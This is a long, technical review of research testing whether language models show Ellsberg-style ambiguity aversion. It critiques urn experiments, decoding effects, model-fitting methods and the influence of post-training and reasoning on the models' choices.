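Only two studies appear to have used Ellsberg's urns to test language models' attitudes to ambiguity. Four large models always chose the urn with known odds in one study, and most of the small models in the other nearly always did. But neither study made that urn slightly worse than the one with unknown odds, so a model that was indifferent between the urns could have given the same answers.

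### Both colours in one prompt

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 16 classic questions, including the two-urn problem, to twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, dating from 2022 to 2024. Urn C held 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn U held 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. The first scenario offered $20 for drawing red from either urn, and the second offered $20 for drawing black. Each model answered 100 times at temperature 0.5.

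The researchers counted an answer as human-like if it violated expected utility theory and matched what most people do. For the urns, that means choosing the known urn for both colours. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all did this in every run. None of the other five questions about preferences got the human-like answer from all four models every time. The table shows the percentage of human-like answers to each question.

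| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown urn, for red and for black | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sure $500 or even chance of $1,000, as a gain and as a loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Sure $5 or 0.1% chance of $5,000, as a gain and as a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-minute drive to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive item | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
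| $100 or, a day later, $110, starting today and in 30 days | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

The models did not copy every human bias, so a general tendency to copy them can't fully explain the urn result. For example, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accepted the 50-50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 in every run, although people tend to turn it down. Declining that bet gives up $5 on average. But a neutral agent loses nothing on average by choosing the known urn if it thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, so even a slight habit could determine which urn it picks.

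One such habit would be taking the more certain option when the average payoffs are equal. As evidence, all four models took the sure $500 in every run over an even chance of $1,000, which has the same average payoff. Risk aversion could explain that choice but not the urn choices, while the habit would explain both. When the same amounts were losses, however, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always took the gamble. If these three models have the habit, it doesn't extend to losses.

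The order of the options may also have influenced the choices, because the known urn always came first. The four models don't always take the first option, since they chose the sure $500, which came second. But order could still matter when the two options seem equally good.

Bini and colleagues also put both colours in one prompt. They told the model to treat the scenarios as completely separate, but it still wrote its choice for black after its choice and explanation for red. A model that rated red as less likely in the unknown urn could have chosen the known urn for red, then repeated that choice for black to match its earlier answer. Separate conversations would have ruled this out.

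The models could not answer that they were indifferent. They had to give a confidence score between 0 and 1, which might have revealed ties, but the researchers analysed these scores only across all the preference questions together. The models also had to make each choice before explaining it. An explanation that mentions the unknown odds could therefore be an after-the-fact justification, so it is weak evidence of why the model chose as it did.

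For the other eight models, the urn results appear only in bar charts, and the statistical comparisons combine all six preference questions. Across the six, newer large models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than older ones. Larger models gave them about 21 points more often than smaller models of the same generation, but that difference was not statistically significant. These averages don't show whether the preference for the known urn became more common. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one of the six questions, so it shared Claude 3 Opus's pattern only if that was the urn question.

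The size comparison is particularly hard to interpret for the GPT family, because Bini and colleagues classed GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o was newer and scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### One colour at varying stakes

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested smaller open-weight models: Llama 3.1, two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo 3 7B. One Olmo version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the instruct version answers directly. A typical prompt offered $30 for drawing a red ball and let the model choose between a "known urn" with 25 red and 25 black balls and an "unknown urn" with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. The researchers varied the prize and the wording and randomised the order of the urns.

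Most of the models chose the known urn at close to the maximum possible rate. Tak and colleagues describe this as ambiguity aversion far stronger than is typical of humans. But the bets paid only on red, so a model with a single prior that made red less likely in the unknown urn would make the same choices.

Tak and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B's instruct version mostly chose according to the order of the options. Its choices looked neutral overall, which made it seem like the exception. With the fixed order that Bini and colleagues used, the same pattern would have looked like a strong preference for the known urn. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each order, because a model that ignores the urns altogether can still average 50%.

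Randomising the order of the options doesn't remove the effect of their labels. The options contained the words "known" and "unknown", so a model biased towards the word "known" would choose that urn in either position. Names such as "left urn" and "right urn" would help to test for this, as would a version in which the known urn contains no winning balls.

Tak and colleagues also gave the models lotteries with stated odds. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, when it reasoned first, switched sharply from a sure amount to a gamble as the gamble's average payoff rose above that amount. It valued gains almost in proportion to their size and took stated probabilities almost at face value. Its preference for the known urn was therefore not part of a general dislike of gambling.

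A slightly pessimistic prior could make a model this sensitive to average payoffs choose the known urn almost every time, while barely changing what the model was willing to pay. At a $30 prize, the known bet is worth $15 on average. If the model gave red a 47.5% chance in the unknown urn, a bet on red there would be worth $14.25, or 5% less, which was the smallest difference that Tak and colleagues tested in the lotteries.

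When models answered without reasoning, their choices between lotteries often barely changed with the average payoffs. If a model doesn't respond to odds stated in the prompt, its preference for one urn is not good evidence of how it treats unknown odds.

### What a rate of 100% measures

The way both studies generated answers can turn a moderate preference into a unanimous one. Besides setting the temperature at 0.5, Bini and colleagues used a common cut-off that keeps only the most likely next words, just enough of them to account for at least 90% of the probability. Suppose that at temperature 1, with no cut-off, a model would choose the known urn 76% of the time. Temperature 0.5 raises this to 91%. If the cut-off comes after the temperature adjustment, as is usual, it removes the other answer, and the model chooses the known urn in all 100 runs.

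| Known-urn rate at temperature 1, no cut-off | At temperature 0.5 | After the 90% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% | 84% |
| 76% | 91% | 100% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 100% |

The calculation applies to these prompts because the model chose before writing its explanation. A rate of 100% therefore doesn't show whether the model only leans towards the known urn or would almost never choose the other. The pattern still holds, because a rate above 75% for each colour gives a sum above 1.5, and the limit is 1 for agents with a single prior and no ties.

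Bini and colleagues also tested whether each rate was above 50%, and the result for the urns was highly significant. This shows that the answer is stable when the model is given the same prompt repeatedly, but not whether a different wording or order would change it.

Tak and colleagues used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always produces its most likely next word. A model that answers directly and gives the known urn a probability of 51% will choose it every time on that prompt. Their rates therefore measure how many combinations of wording, order and prize led the model to choose the known urn, rather than how strongly it preferred that urn in any one of them. Greedy decoding also makes it harder to detect an effect of prize size, because a rate already near 100% has little room to rise.

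Matching probabilities would directly measure how strongly a model avoids ambiguity. A model with a matching probability of 0.49 would be almost neutral and one with 0.30 would be clearly averse, but either could choose the known urn in every run of the two published tests.

### Comparison with people

In many human studies, 60 to 70% of people appear ambiguity-averse, but this figure is not directly comparable to the models' 100%. The human figure is a share of different people, while each model's figure is a share of 100 answers from the same network and prompt. Bini and colleagues treat each of those answers as a separate participant, whereas a person who always takes the known urn counts only once in the human figure.

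The evidence is much weaker if each model counts as one subject. If 65% of people choose the known urn, four people picked at random will all choose it about 18% of the time, so four unanimous models are weak evidence that models are more averse to unknown odds than people are. The evidence is weaker still because the four companies train on overlapping text and use similar methods, so the models are not independent.

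Averages also hide differences between people. Dembo and colleagues found that subjects varied considerably in how consistent their choices were with expected utility and with rival theories. They also found that the rival theories had more scope to explain choices when the odds were unknown than when they were known. An equivalent study of language models would need many bets per model to separate models whose choices fit expected utility from those whose choices don't.

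Choosing as most people do does not prove that a model is ambiguity-averse either, as the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues suggests. The two-ball bet that Jabarian and Lazarus gave people would be an especially useful test, because the unknown urn is never the worse choice. An ambiguity-averse agent has no reason to avoid that urn, but a model that imitates people might avoid it anyway.

### Explanations that still fit

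The two studies leave different explanations open, because Bini and colleagues varied the winning colour but not the order, and Tak and colleagues did the reverse.

| Explanation | Bini and colleagues, four large models | Tak and colleagues, models near 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | Fits | Fits |
| Indifference, with ties going to the known urn | Fits | Fits |
| Single prior, pessimistic about red | Fits only if the model repeated its first answer | Fits |
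| Suspicion that someone stacked the unknown urn | Fits | Fits |
| Dislike of two-stage odds, or trouble with them | Fits | Fits |
| Always taking the first option | Conflicts with the choice of the sure $500 | Conflicts with the random order |
| Repeating a familiar answer to a famous puzzle | Fits | Fits |

The evidence against a pessimistic prior comes mainly from four models that are now at least two years old. It is fairly good evidence about those models, but it doesn't apply to the smaller ones, which were never offered a bet on black.

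Indifference is the easiest remaining explanation to test, using the known urn with 49 red, 49 black and 2 green balls. If the four large models still chose the known urn every time, indifference could not explain their choices. If they switched, that would show that they had always chosen the known urn before only because the two options were equally good.

A disguised version of the puzzle would help to test whether the models are repeating a familiar answer. Bini and colleagues used almost the original puzzle, with the same 100 balls and two colours. Tak and colleagues changed the number of balls to 50, but a model could easily recognise the problem from the two urns. The models don't always repeat the usual human response to the other classic questions, but that doesn't settle the matter, because there may be more text that endorses choosing the known urn than text that endorses, say,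 refusing a favourable bet.

### Newer models and other kinds of bet

There appears to be no published Ellsberg test of the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. The newest models in the two studies are Qwen3 and Olmo 3, small models from 2025. There also appear to be no tests with three-colour urns, losses, small probabilities or natural events such as tomorrow's temperature. No model appears in both studies, and in both the models chose directly between two urns. It is therefore unknown whether any one model shows the same attitude when it chooses an urn, states a price for a bet or bets on something other than an urn.

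Some studies of newer models come close to testing attitudes to ambiguity. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 frontier and open models with people, using both gambles with explicit odds and gambles presented through experience. Learning from experience usually leaves the odds partly unknown, but neither this study, which concerns risky choice, nor Helzner's urn study measures an attitude to ambiguity.

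Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, included GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a study of odds expressed in words. The models chose between a stated chance of a prize and a chance described only by a phrase such as "uncertain" or "very unlikely". The researchers found the stated chance at which a model would take each option half the time. This matching probability depends on both how the model interprets the phrase and its attitude to vagueness. A model that switches at 40% for "uncertain" may dislike vague odds, or it may take the word to mean 40%. People in an earlier study translated "uncertain" as 50%.

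Betting on both sides would help separate the two. Wang and colleagues paired likely and unlikely phrases in a later stage, but they scaled each pair's probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model valued two complementary phrases at 30% and 50%, scaling would turn these into 37.5% and 62.5%, removing the 20-point shortfall that might have been a sign of ambiguity aversion. They also told the two reasoning models not to calculate expected values, so even the models' choices between known odds may not show what they do by default.

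The dataset from Kratochvíl and colleagues already includes a three-colour test with human answers for comparison. An urn holds 15 balls, of which 5 are red and the other 10 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In the first question, people choose a winning colour and state the most they would pay to play for 100 Czech crowns. In the second, yellow always wins, and they choose whether red or black should win as well. Someone with the Ellsberg pattern chooses red in the first question and black in the second.

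The first question is a strong test on its own because the subject chooses the colour. Black and yellow have a combined probability of 2/3, so at least one of them must have a probability of 1/3 or more, and no single prior can make red strictly the best choice. Red could still tie for best, but an urn of 150 balls with 49 red ones would rule that out. The likelier of black and yellow would then have a probability of at least 0.337, compared with 0.327 for red. The amounts a model was willing to pay would also show whether it priced the bets consistently with its choices.

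Losses and small probabilities matter because people often seek ambiguity in those cases. To test losses, the tester can keep the known urn with 49 red, 49 black and 2 green balls but make the named colour lose $20 instead of winning $20. The known urn is then slightly safer. No single prior can explain choosing the unknown urn for both colours, since red and black would each need a probability of 0.49 or less in that urn. When Bini and colleagues changed gains to losses, three of the four large models switched from the sure amount to the gamble, which gives some reason to try this test.

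A test with small probabilities could offer a choice between a bet on one colour from an unknown urn, which holds balls of up to ten colours, and a known 0.11 chance of the same prize. A model that chose the urn when betting on one colour might think that colour was common. If it chose the urn for each of the ten colours in turn, each would need a probability of at least 0.11. These would add up to at least 1.1, which no single prior allows. Many people seek ambiguity in this kind of test but avoid it in the two-urn problem, and a model could do the same, so a result from even odds should not be treated as the model's general attitude to ambiguity.

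## Fitting decision models to a language model's choices

Suppose a language model takes the known urn 17 times out of 20 when red wins and 16 times out of 20 when black wins. No exact theory of choice fits these answers, because an agent with a fixed strict preference would give the same answer every time. To compare explanations, a tester has to add some error to each one and calculate the probability of the observed answers under that explanation, which is called its *likelihood*.

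### Adding error to three explanations

In the test where the known urn holds 49 red, 49 black and 2 green balls, no single prior justifies choosing that urn for both colours. Suppose three agents take this test, and each picks the urn it doesn't prefer 10% of the time, independently on each question. A neutral agent prefers the unknown urn for both colours. A pessimist who gives red a probability of 0.3 in the unknown urn prefers the known urn for red only. A maxmin agent whose credal set puts the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 values either bet on the unknown urn at 0.4, so it prefers the known urn for both.

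| Agent | Known urn for both | For red only | For black only | For neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral single prior | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Single prior, pessimistic about red | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Maxmin, red between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

No single prior can raise the first figure above 0.09, because at least one of the two known-urn answers has to be a slip. A tester who initially thought the three agents equally likely would, after one pair of known-urn answers, give the maxmin agent a probability of 0.81/0.91, or 89%. A second such pair would raise this to 99%. The comparison covers only the agents in the table. An agent that suspects the tester of stacking the urn would make the same choices as the maxmin agent on these bets, so the tester would need different bets to tell them apart.

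The limit of 0.09 also assumes that the prior stays the same from one conversation to the next. If a language model sometimes concludes that red is rare and sometimes that black is rare, the limit rises to 0.25. The errors also have to be independent. New wordings are better evidence than repeats of one prompt, because a model that misreads a wording may misread it every time, and a hundred repeats could then provide little more evidence than one.

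The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the assumed error rate. With the counts of 17 and 16, the answers about red don't separate the maxmin agent from the pessimist, since both should take the known urn. At an error rate of 10%, 16 of the answers about black favour maxmin by 9 to 1 each and 4 favour the pessimist by as much, so the overall ratio is 9 to the power of 12, or about 280 billion to 1. If each agent instead gets the error rate that suits it best (17.5% for maxmin and 47.5% for the pessimist), the ratio drops to about 9,000 to 1. That is still decisive, but the first figure came mostly from fixing the error rate at 10%. The tester also has to keep error rates below 50%, because a neutral agent that errs 82.5% of the time behaves exactly like a maxmin agent that errs 17.5% of the time.

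### Errors that depend on the stakes

A fixed error rate is unrealistic because slips are more likely when two options are almost equally good. The *softmax rule* allows for this. If V(r) is the value of option r, the agent chooses it with probability

P(r) = exp(α·V(r)) / Σ_j exp(α·V(j)),

where the sum covers all the options on offer. The *sensitivity* α is zero for an agent that chooses at random, and as it grows the agent picks the best option more and more reliably. This α has nothing to do with the weight on the worst case in α-maxmin.

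Under this rule, the 49–49–2 urn is a weaker test. For the maxmin agent, the urns differ in value by 0.09, so an error rate of 10% requires a sensitivity of 24.4. For a neutral agent, they differ by only 0.01, so with the same sensitivity it takes the known urn 44% of the time for each colour and 19% of the time for both. A known urn with 45 red, 45 black and 10 green balls works better, because the maxmin agent takes it for both colours 60% of the time and the neutral agent only 5% of the time. The maxmin agent is then about 11 times as likely as the neutral agent to choose the known urn for both colours, compared with 4 times for the 49–49–2 urn. The 49–49–2 urn is enough to break ties in an agent that makes no errors, but testing a noisy agent requires a larger difference in value between the urns.

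In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) uses α in the softmax rule to measure how reliably an agent's choices follow expected utility. V is the option's expected utility, calculated from the agent's own beliefs and utilities. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. α is meaningful only on a fixed scale, because doubling every utility and halving α leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. On this scale, if one of two gambles has an expected utility 0.02 higher than the other, an agent with α = 110 picks it 90% of the time and an agent with α = 52 picks it 74%.

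### Beliefs and utilities that trade off

Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, and different combinations of beliefs and utilities can give the same expected utility. Suppose a gamble pays $0, $1 or $2, with utilities of 0, v and 1. If the agent gives $1 a probability of 0.4 and $2 a probability of 0.1, and v is 0.5, the gamble's expected utility is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the probability of $1 stays at 0.4, the probability of $2 is 0.2 and v is 0.25. Choices among other gambles narrow the possibilities, but slowly. In Helzner's simulations, the fit recovered α fairly well from a few dozen choices, but the estimates of beliefs and utilities stayed vague and their errors tended to be correlated.

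When a gamble's odds are stated, the beliefs are known and only the utilities are left to estimate. Unlimited data from varied enough gambles of this kind would identify the utilities exactly. Helzner tested how much these gambles add to a realistic dataset by comparing 50 simulated choices under unknown odds with 25 of those plus 25 under stated odds. The mixed set narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by about 0.8% and did not detectably improve the estimate of α. By contrast, doubling the choices under unknown odds from 25 to 50 cut the error in α by 27%. Helzner had not chosen the stated-odds gambles to be informative, and better ones exist, such as a choice between a certain middle prize and an even chance of the best or the worst.

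A tester who wants to study only ambiguity can avoid this trade-off by measuring matching probabilities, which don't depend on the utility of the prize. The tester can then get α from how steeply choices switch from one option to the other.

Putting a language model's stated probabilities into the formula can be misleading, because its choices can change while those probabilities barely move. In Zheng's (2026) *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, language models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing irrelevant images, and separately stated the probability that the risky asset was good. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the stated probabilities, which stayed close to the Bayesian ones. An analyst who treated those probabilities as the model's beliefs would have to explain the shift in some other way, and could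 easily mistake the effect of the images for a change in attitude to risk.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on claims and urns

Helzner applied his measure to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. In one, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose among urn gambles paying $0 to $3. The 30 gambles were in three tiers: 8 gave the count for every colour of ball, 12 gave limits such as "at least" or "at most" for some colours, and 10 gave the count for only one colour. He ran each model at five temperatures, with 300 choices at each. These came from 100 problems with two to four options, each presented three times with the options in a different order.

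The models first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose using those assessments rather than directly from the descriptions. An embedding model converted each assessment into a list of numbers, which Helzner reduced to 32, and the fit inferred beliefs from these. The fit did not use the actual ball counts, even for the gambles with known odds. The measured sensitivity therefore reflects both assessing and choosing, and temperature could have affected either stage.

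GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity on the urns fell from 110 to 107, 100, 84 and 52 as temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. Claude's showed no detectable trend between temperatures 0 and 1, with estimates of 85, 56, 82, 53 and 66. The table gives the change in α per unit of temperature.

| Model and task | Slope | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
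| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

On the urns, this apparent difference between the two language models depends heavily on one temperature, 1.5. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), the detailed report on GPT-4o's urn choices, gives a probability of only 0.53 that sensitivity fell between temperatures 0 and 0.3, but 0.91 that it fell between 1.0 and 1.5. Anthropic's interface stops at 1.0, so Claude was not tested at 1.5. When Helzner (2026), in *Prior Calibration, Model Checks, and the Per-LLM Ellsberg Results*, left out temperature 1.5, the interval for GPT-4o's slope included zero and the probability of a decline was 0.77, the same as Claude's.

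In *Factorial Synthesis*, Helzner (2026) also compared the slopes directly. The probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper fell from 0.80 to 0.61 on the urns once both models covered the same range, but stayed at about 0.82 on insurance claims. He calls the comparison exploratory. He assembled the two-by-two design after his first result failed to replicate, did not pre-register it, and fitted the four combinations separately. The same temperature setting may also have different effects in different companies' systems.

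Claude's flat results are not evidence that temperature has no effect on it. Helzner calculated that, on the insurance claims, the study could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, which is larger than the slope he found for GPT-4o on the same task.

The estimate at temperature 0 shows that α measures more than random slips. GPT-4o's answers are almost deterministic at that temperature, so a model that fully explained its choices would need hardly any error, and α could be enormous. The estimate of 110 reflects Helzner's prior for α, which gave more weight to lower values, and possibly also regularities that the decision model leaves out, such as an effect of the order of the options.

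### Why this fit can't test for ambiguity aversion

Helzner's decision model assumes expected utility, so it has no parameter for attitude to ambiguity. If a language model has such an attitude, its effect on the model's choices will show up in the fit as something else.

An expected-utility fit can record ambiguity aversion as pessimism. The maxmin agent, for example, values a bet on red and a bet on black from the same urn at 0.4 each. In the urn study, the 32 numbers per assessment could give each of the 30 gambles its own beliefs, constrained only by the prior on those beliefs. A fit with that freedom could give red a winning probability of 0.4 when evaluating one bet and black a probability of 0.4 when evaluating the other. The agent would then look like a highly sensitive maximiser of expected utility, even though probabilities that sum to 0.8 are the Ellsberg pattern. Any part of the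 aversion that odd beliefs can't reproduce would lower the estimated sensitivity, α, as though the agent were careless. The estimate of α is therefore not evidence of whether an agent is neutral or averse to ambiguity.

Helzner also pooled the three tiers to estimate a single α. Separate estimates would show whether choices become less predictable as the odds become vaguer, but confusion would make them less predictable as easily as aversion would.

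To detect ambiguity aversion, a fit has to assign probabilities to the balls in the urn instead of to each bet, so that bets on red and black share them. It also needs a parameter for the attitude to ambiguity, whose estimate we can compare with the value for neutrality. The maxmin rule is awkward to fit because the worst distribution can switch abruptly as the parameters change, and the usual fitting algorithms rely on smooth changes. Smoothing these switches adds a second sharpness parameter, which Helzner expects would be hard to distinguish from α. The smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues avoids the problem.

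### Tests that assume no formula

The methods so far depend on choosing the right formula for utility and error. *Revealed-preference tests* mostly avoid this by checking whether any well-behaved utility function could produce a person's choices. They need many choices at varied prices. Dembo and colleagues used an existing experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Each asset paid out in one of three states. The second state had a known probability of 1/3, but how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two was unknown.

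Two budgets can be enough to reveal the Ellsberg pattern. Suppose a person has 11 tokens to spend in each of these:

| Budget | Prices of assets 1, 2, 3 | Units bought |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Second | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

In the first budget, the person buys more of asset 2 than of asset 1, which costs half as much. Swapping those two quantities would have saved a token. Under a single prior, the swap would also have been at least as good unless state 1 had a probability below 1/3. By the same reasoning, a single prior can explain the choice in the second budget only if state 3 has a probability below 1/3. The probabilities of these two states must sum to 2/3, so no single prior can explain both choices, whatever the person's attitude to risk. A maxmin agent could make both choices.

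People make mistakes, so the test gives a score instead of a pass or fail. Suppose someone buys bundle A for 100 when bundle B costs 95, and another time buys B for 100 when A costs 95. The first choice implies that they prefer A, and the second that they prefer B. Treating each budget as 5% smaller removes the contradiction, so the score is 0.95. Dembo and colleagues calculated such scores for several kinds of rule. The table shows the share of people who scored above each level.

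| Rule the choices have to fit | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule that respects the known odds and treats the two unknown states alike | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |
| Weighted best and worst case | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Equal probabilities, without the expected-utility formula | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Equal probabilities, with the expected-utility formula | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

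The first row has to be the highest because it includes all the other rules, so its lead alone is not evidence in its favor. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated people who chose at random but whose choices fitted equal probabilities as well as the real subjects' choices did. Allowing several priors improved the fit more for the real people than for the simulated ones, which random error would not explain. They also tried the full range of single priors. Equal probabilities fitted about as well as any other, so a pessimistic single prior does not account for the gap. The best-fitting weight on the worst case averaged only slightly above 0.5, which indicates mild aversion.

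Under the weighted rule, even 50 choices can't separate beliefs from attitudes, just as a pair of urn bets can't. Someone who thinks each unknown probability could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and puts weight 0.75 on the worst case, would divide every budget exactly like someone who thinks each lies between 1/6 and 1/2 and considers only the worst case. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model, because its restrictions depend jointly on the utility function, the attitude and the second-order probabilities, all unobserved.

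Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran a simpler version on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each of 25 sets of prices, the model divided 100 points between two assets with known, equal chances of paying out. The researchers repeated the series 100 times. The model's average score was 0.998, compared with 0.980 for people given the same task. The test could detect random behaviour, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers contradicted themselves at least once.

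GPT-3.5's score depended on how the choices were presented. Stating the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point lowered it to 0.901, and making the model pick from 11 listed options lowered it to 0.843. People's scores also fell, but by less. Even the 0.901 overstates how well the model did. In the original wording, GPT-3.5 bought less of an asset almost every time its relative price rose, with a rank correlation of −0.98. In the new wording the correlation was −0.05, so its purchases barely responded to price.

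A model that always spends 50 points on each asset gets a perfect score because it never contradicts itself, even though it isn't weighing anything. This matters for an ambiguity version of the test, because the main sign of ambiguity aversion in the three-asset experiment is buying similar amounts of the two assets with unknown odds, which makes the payoff similar whichever of those two states occurs. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 fell back on even splits when the wording was unfamiliar, and a language model with that habit could look ambiguity-averse. Repeating the same budgets with all three probabilities stated would reveal the habit, because ambiguity aversion would no longer be a reason to even out those two assets in particular.

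### When to call an attitude consistent

Predicting new choices is a better test of a decision model than fitting one set of answers, because a decision model with an adjustable attitude can always fit those answers at least as well as its neutral version. Suppose a language model's answers with 49 and 45 winning balls in the known urn suggest the maxmin agent above, with the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 and a sensitivity of 24.4. With only 35 winning balls in the known urn, that agent should choose the unknown urn about 77% of the time. If the language model still chooses the known urn nearly every time, that agent does not describe how it chooses, however well it fitted the first answers.

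For a likelihood comparison, the tester should fit each explanation to the answers from some wordings, use it to predict the answers to others, and give it its own error rate. The comparison should also include rival explanations that predict the same answers, along with bets on which their predictions differ. For a fit like Helzner's, before involving any language model, the tester should simulate agents with known attitudes answering the planned questions and check that the fit recovers those attitudes. If the fit identifies a simulated maxmin agent as a pessimist, more data from the real model won't help.

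A revealed-preference test needs enough overlapping budgets for random choosers to fail, a check of whether any single prior could explain the choices, and evidence that choices respond to prices. It also needs at least two response formats. GPT-3.5's consistency score of 0.998 would have passed almost any threshold, but it fell when the model chose from a list instead of typing an amount.

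## How post-training, written reasoning and personas change the choices

Besides the answer format, a language model's choices can depend on its post-training, on whether it reasons in writing first, and on the role a prompt gives it. Most experiments on these influences used bets with stated odds, so they concern risk. Only Tak and colleagues report how any of these influences affects a choice between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds.

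### Human feedback

*Post-training* is the training that follows a model's initial training on text. It usually includes instruction tuning on example answers, training on human ratings of the model's own answers, and training on problems with checkable solutions. Giving the same bets to one network before and after each stage would isolate that stage's effect. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for Ellsberg's urns. The comparisons described earlier, such as those on coin flips, concern forecasts rather than bets.

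Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback is partly why newer and larger models answered questions about preferences more like humans. Their experiment can't test this, because all twelve models were trained on human feedback. The newer models also differed in other ways. Llama 3, for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, compared with about 2 trillion for Llama 2.

The conjecture is plausible, and a short calculation shows how feedback could turn a common human preference into a nearly universal answer. Suppose 65% of raters prefer an answer that takes the known urn to one that takes the unknown urn. A standard reward model then scores the known-urn answer higher by log(0.65/0.35). Training raises the average score minus c times the KL divergence from the starting model, where c controls how far the model may move. At the optimum, the odds of the known-urn answer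 are

new odds = old odds × (0.65/0.35)^(1/c).

A model that starts out choosing the known urn 50% of the time ends up choosing it 65% of the time if c is 1, 78% if c is 0.5 and 99.8% if c is 0.1. Models that choose the known urn every time could therefore have learned from raters who preferred it only two times in three. This assumes the raters compared such answers, or that the model generalised from similar ones.

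Other results from the same experiment limit what feedback can explain. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B lacked the usual human reluctance to risk a loss, so training did not amplify every common taste. On ten questions about beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy, the newer and larger models were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two. Raters may reward correct answers to questions that have them, and familiar preferences otherwise, but Bini and colleagues suggest that the newer and larger models did better on the belief questions because they had more training data and computing power.

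An open model with published checkpoints would allow a direct test of the conjecture. A pretrained network continues text and may not follow instructions, so the tester should write the urn problem as a passage whose next word is the choice, and use that passage at every stage. With 49 red, 49 black and 2 green balls in the known urn, the two known-urn frequencies might already sum to more than 1 before post-training, in which case the pretraining text would be enough to produce the pattern. A sum that passed 1 only after training on ratings would support the conjecture.

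Evidence about alignment training and risk does not fill this gap, because risk aversion can't explain a preference for Ellsberg's known urn in models any more than it can in people. Bini and colleagues cite such work by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), on how aligning models with human ethical standards shapes their risk preferences in finance.

### Training in mathematical reasoning

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models in a study that comes closer to isolating one part of post-training, although it too concerns risk. They used three pairs of gambles and varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they asked for. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. Each model answered every version ten times. They then correlated each model's choice rates with those of 360 people and with those of an agent that always chooses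 the gamble with the higher average payoff.

The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff-maximising agent. The conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5. None of the leading models was very similar to people. The highest correlation with people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These leading models differ in too many ways for us to tell what separates the groups, so the open models are more informative. Ge and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B with and without training in mathematical reasoning. In each case, the version with this training behaved much more like the payoff-maximising agent. Other parts of training appeared to matter little.

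The pairs don't fully separate the effect of training from that of written reasoning, because a model trained to reason also tends to write more before it answers. But asking for a mathematical explanation did not have the same effect as the training. Models were typically closer to the payoff-maximising agent when they gave a one-sentence justification than when they gave a mathematical explanation or no explanation.

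The order of the options also strongly influenced the conversational models, but hardly affected the reasoning models. This matters for urn tests such as the one by Bini and colleagues, which always listed the known urn first. If a later model chose that urn less often, that could be because training had removed an order effect.

The lists of past payoffs bring the experiment closer to ambiguity because they leave the true chances uncertain. A gamble with a 70% chance of $100, for example, might pay out 15 times in 20. All the leading models moved away from payoff maximisation when they were given lists instead of odds, and the conversational ones moved much further. An attitude to ambiguity could contribute to this, but so could trouble with counting. Both gambles in a pair appeared as lists, so the models never had an option with known odds to choose.

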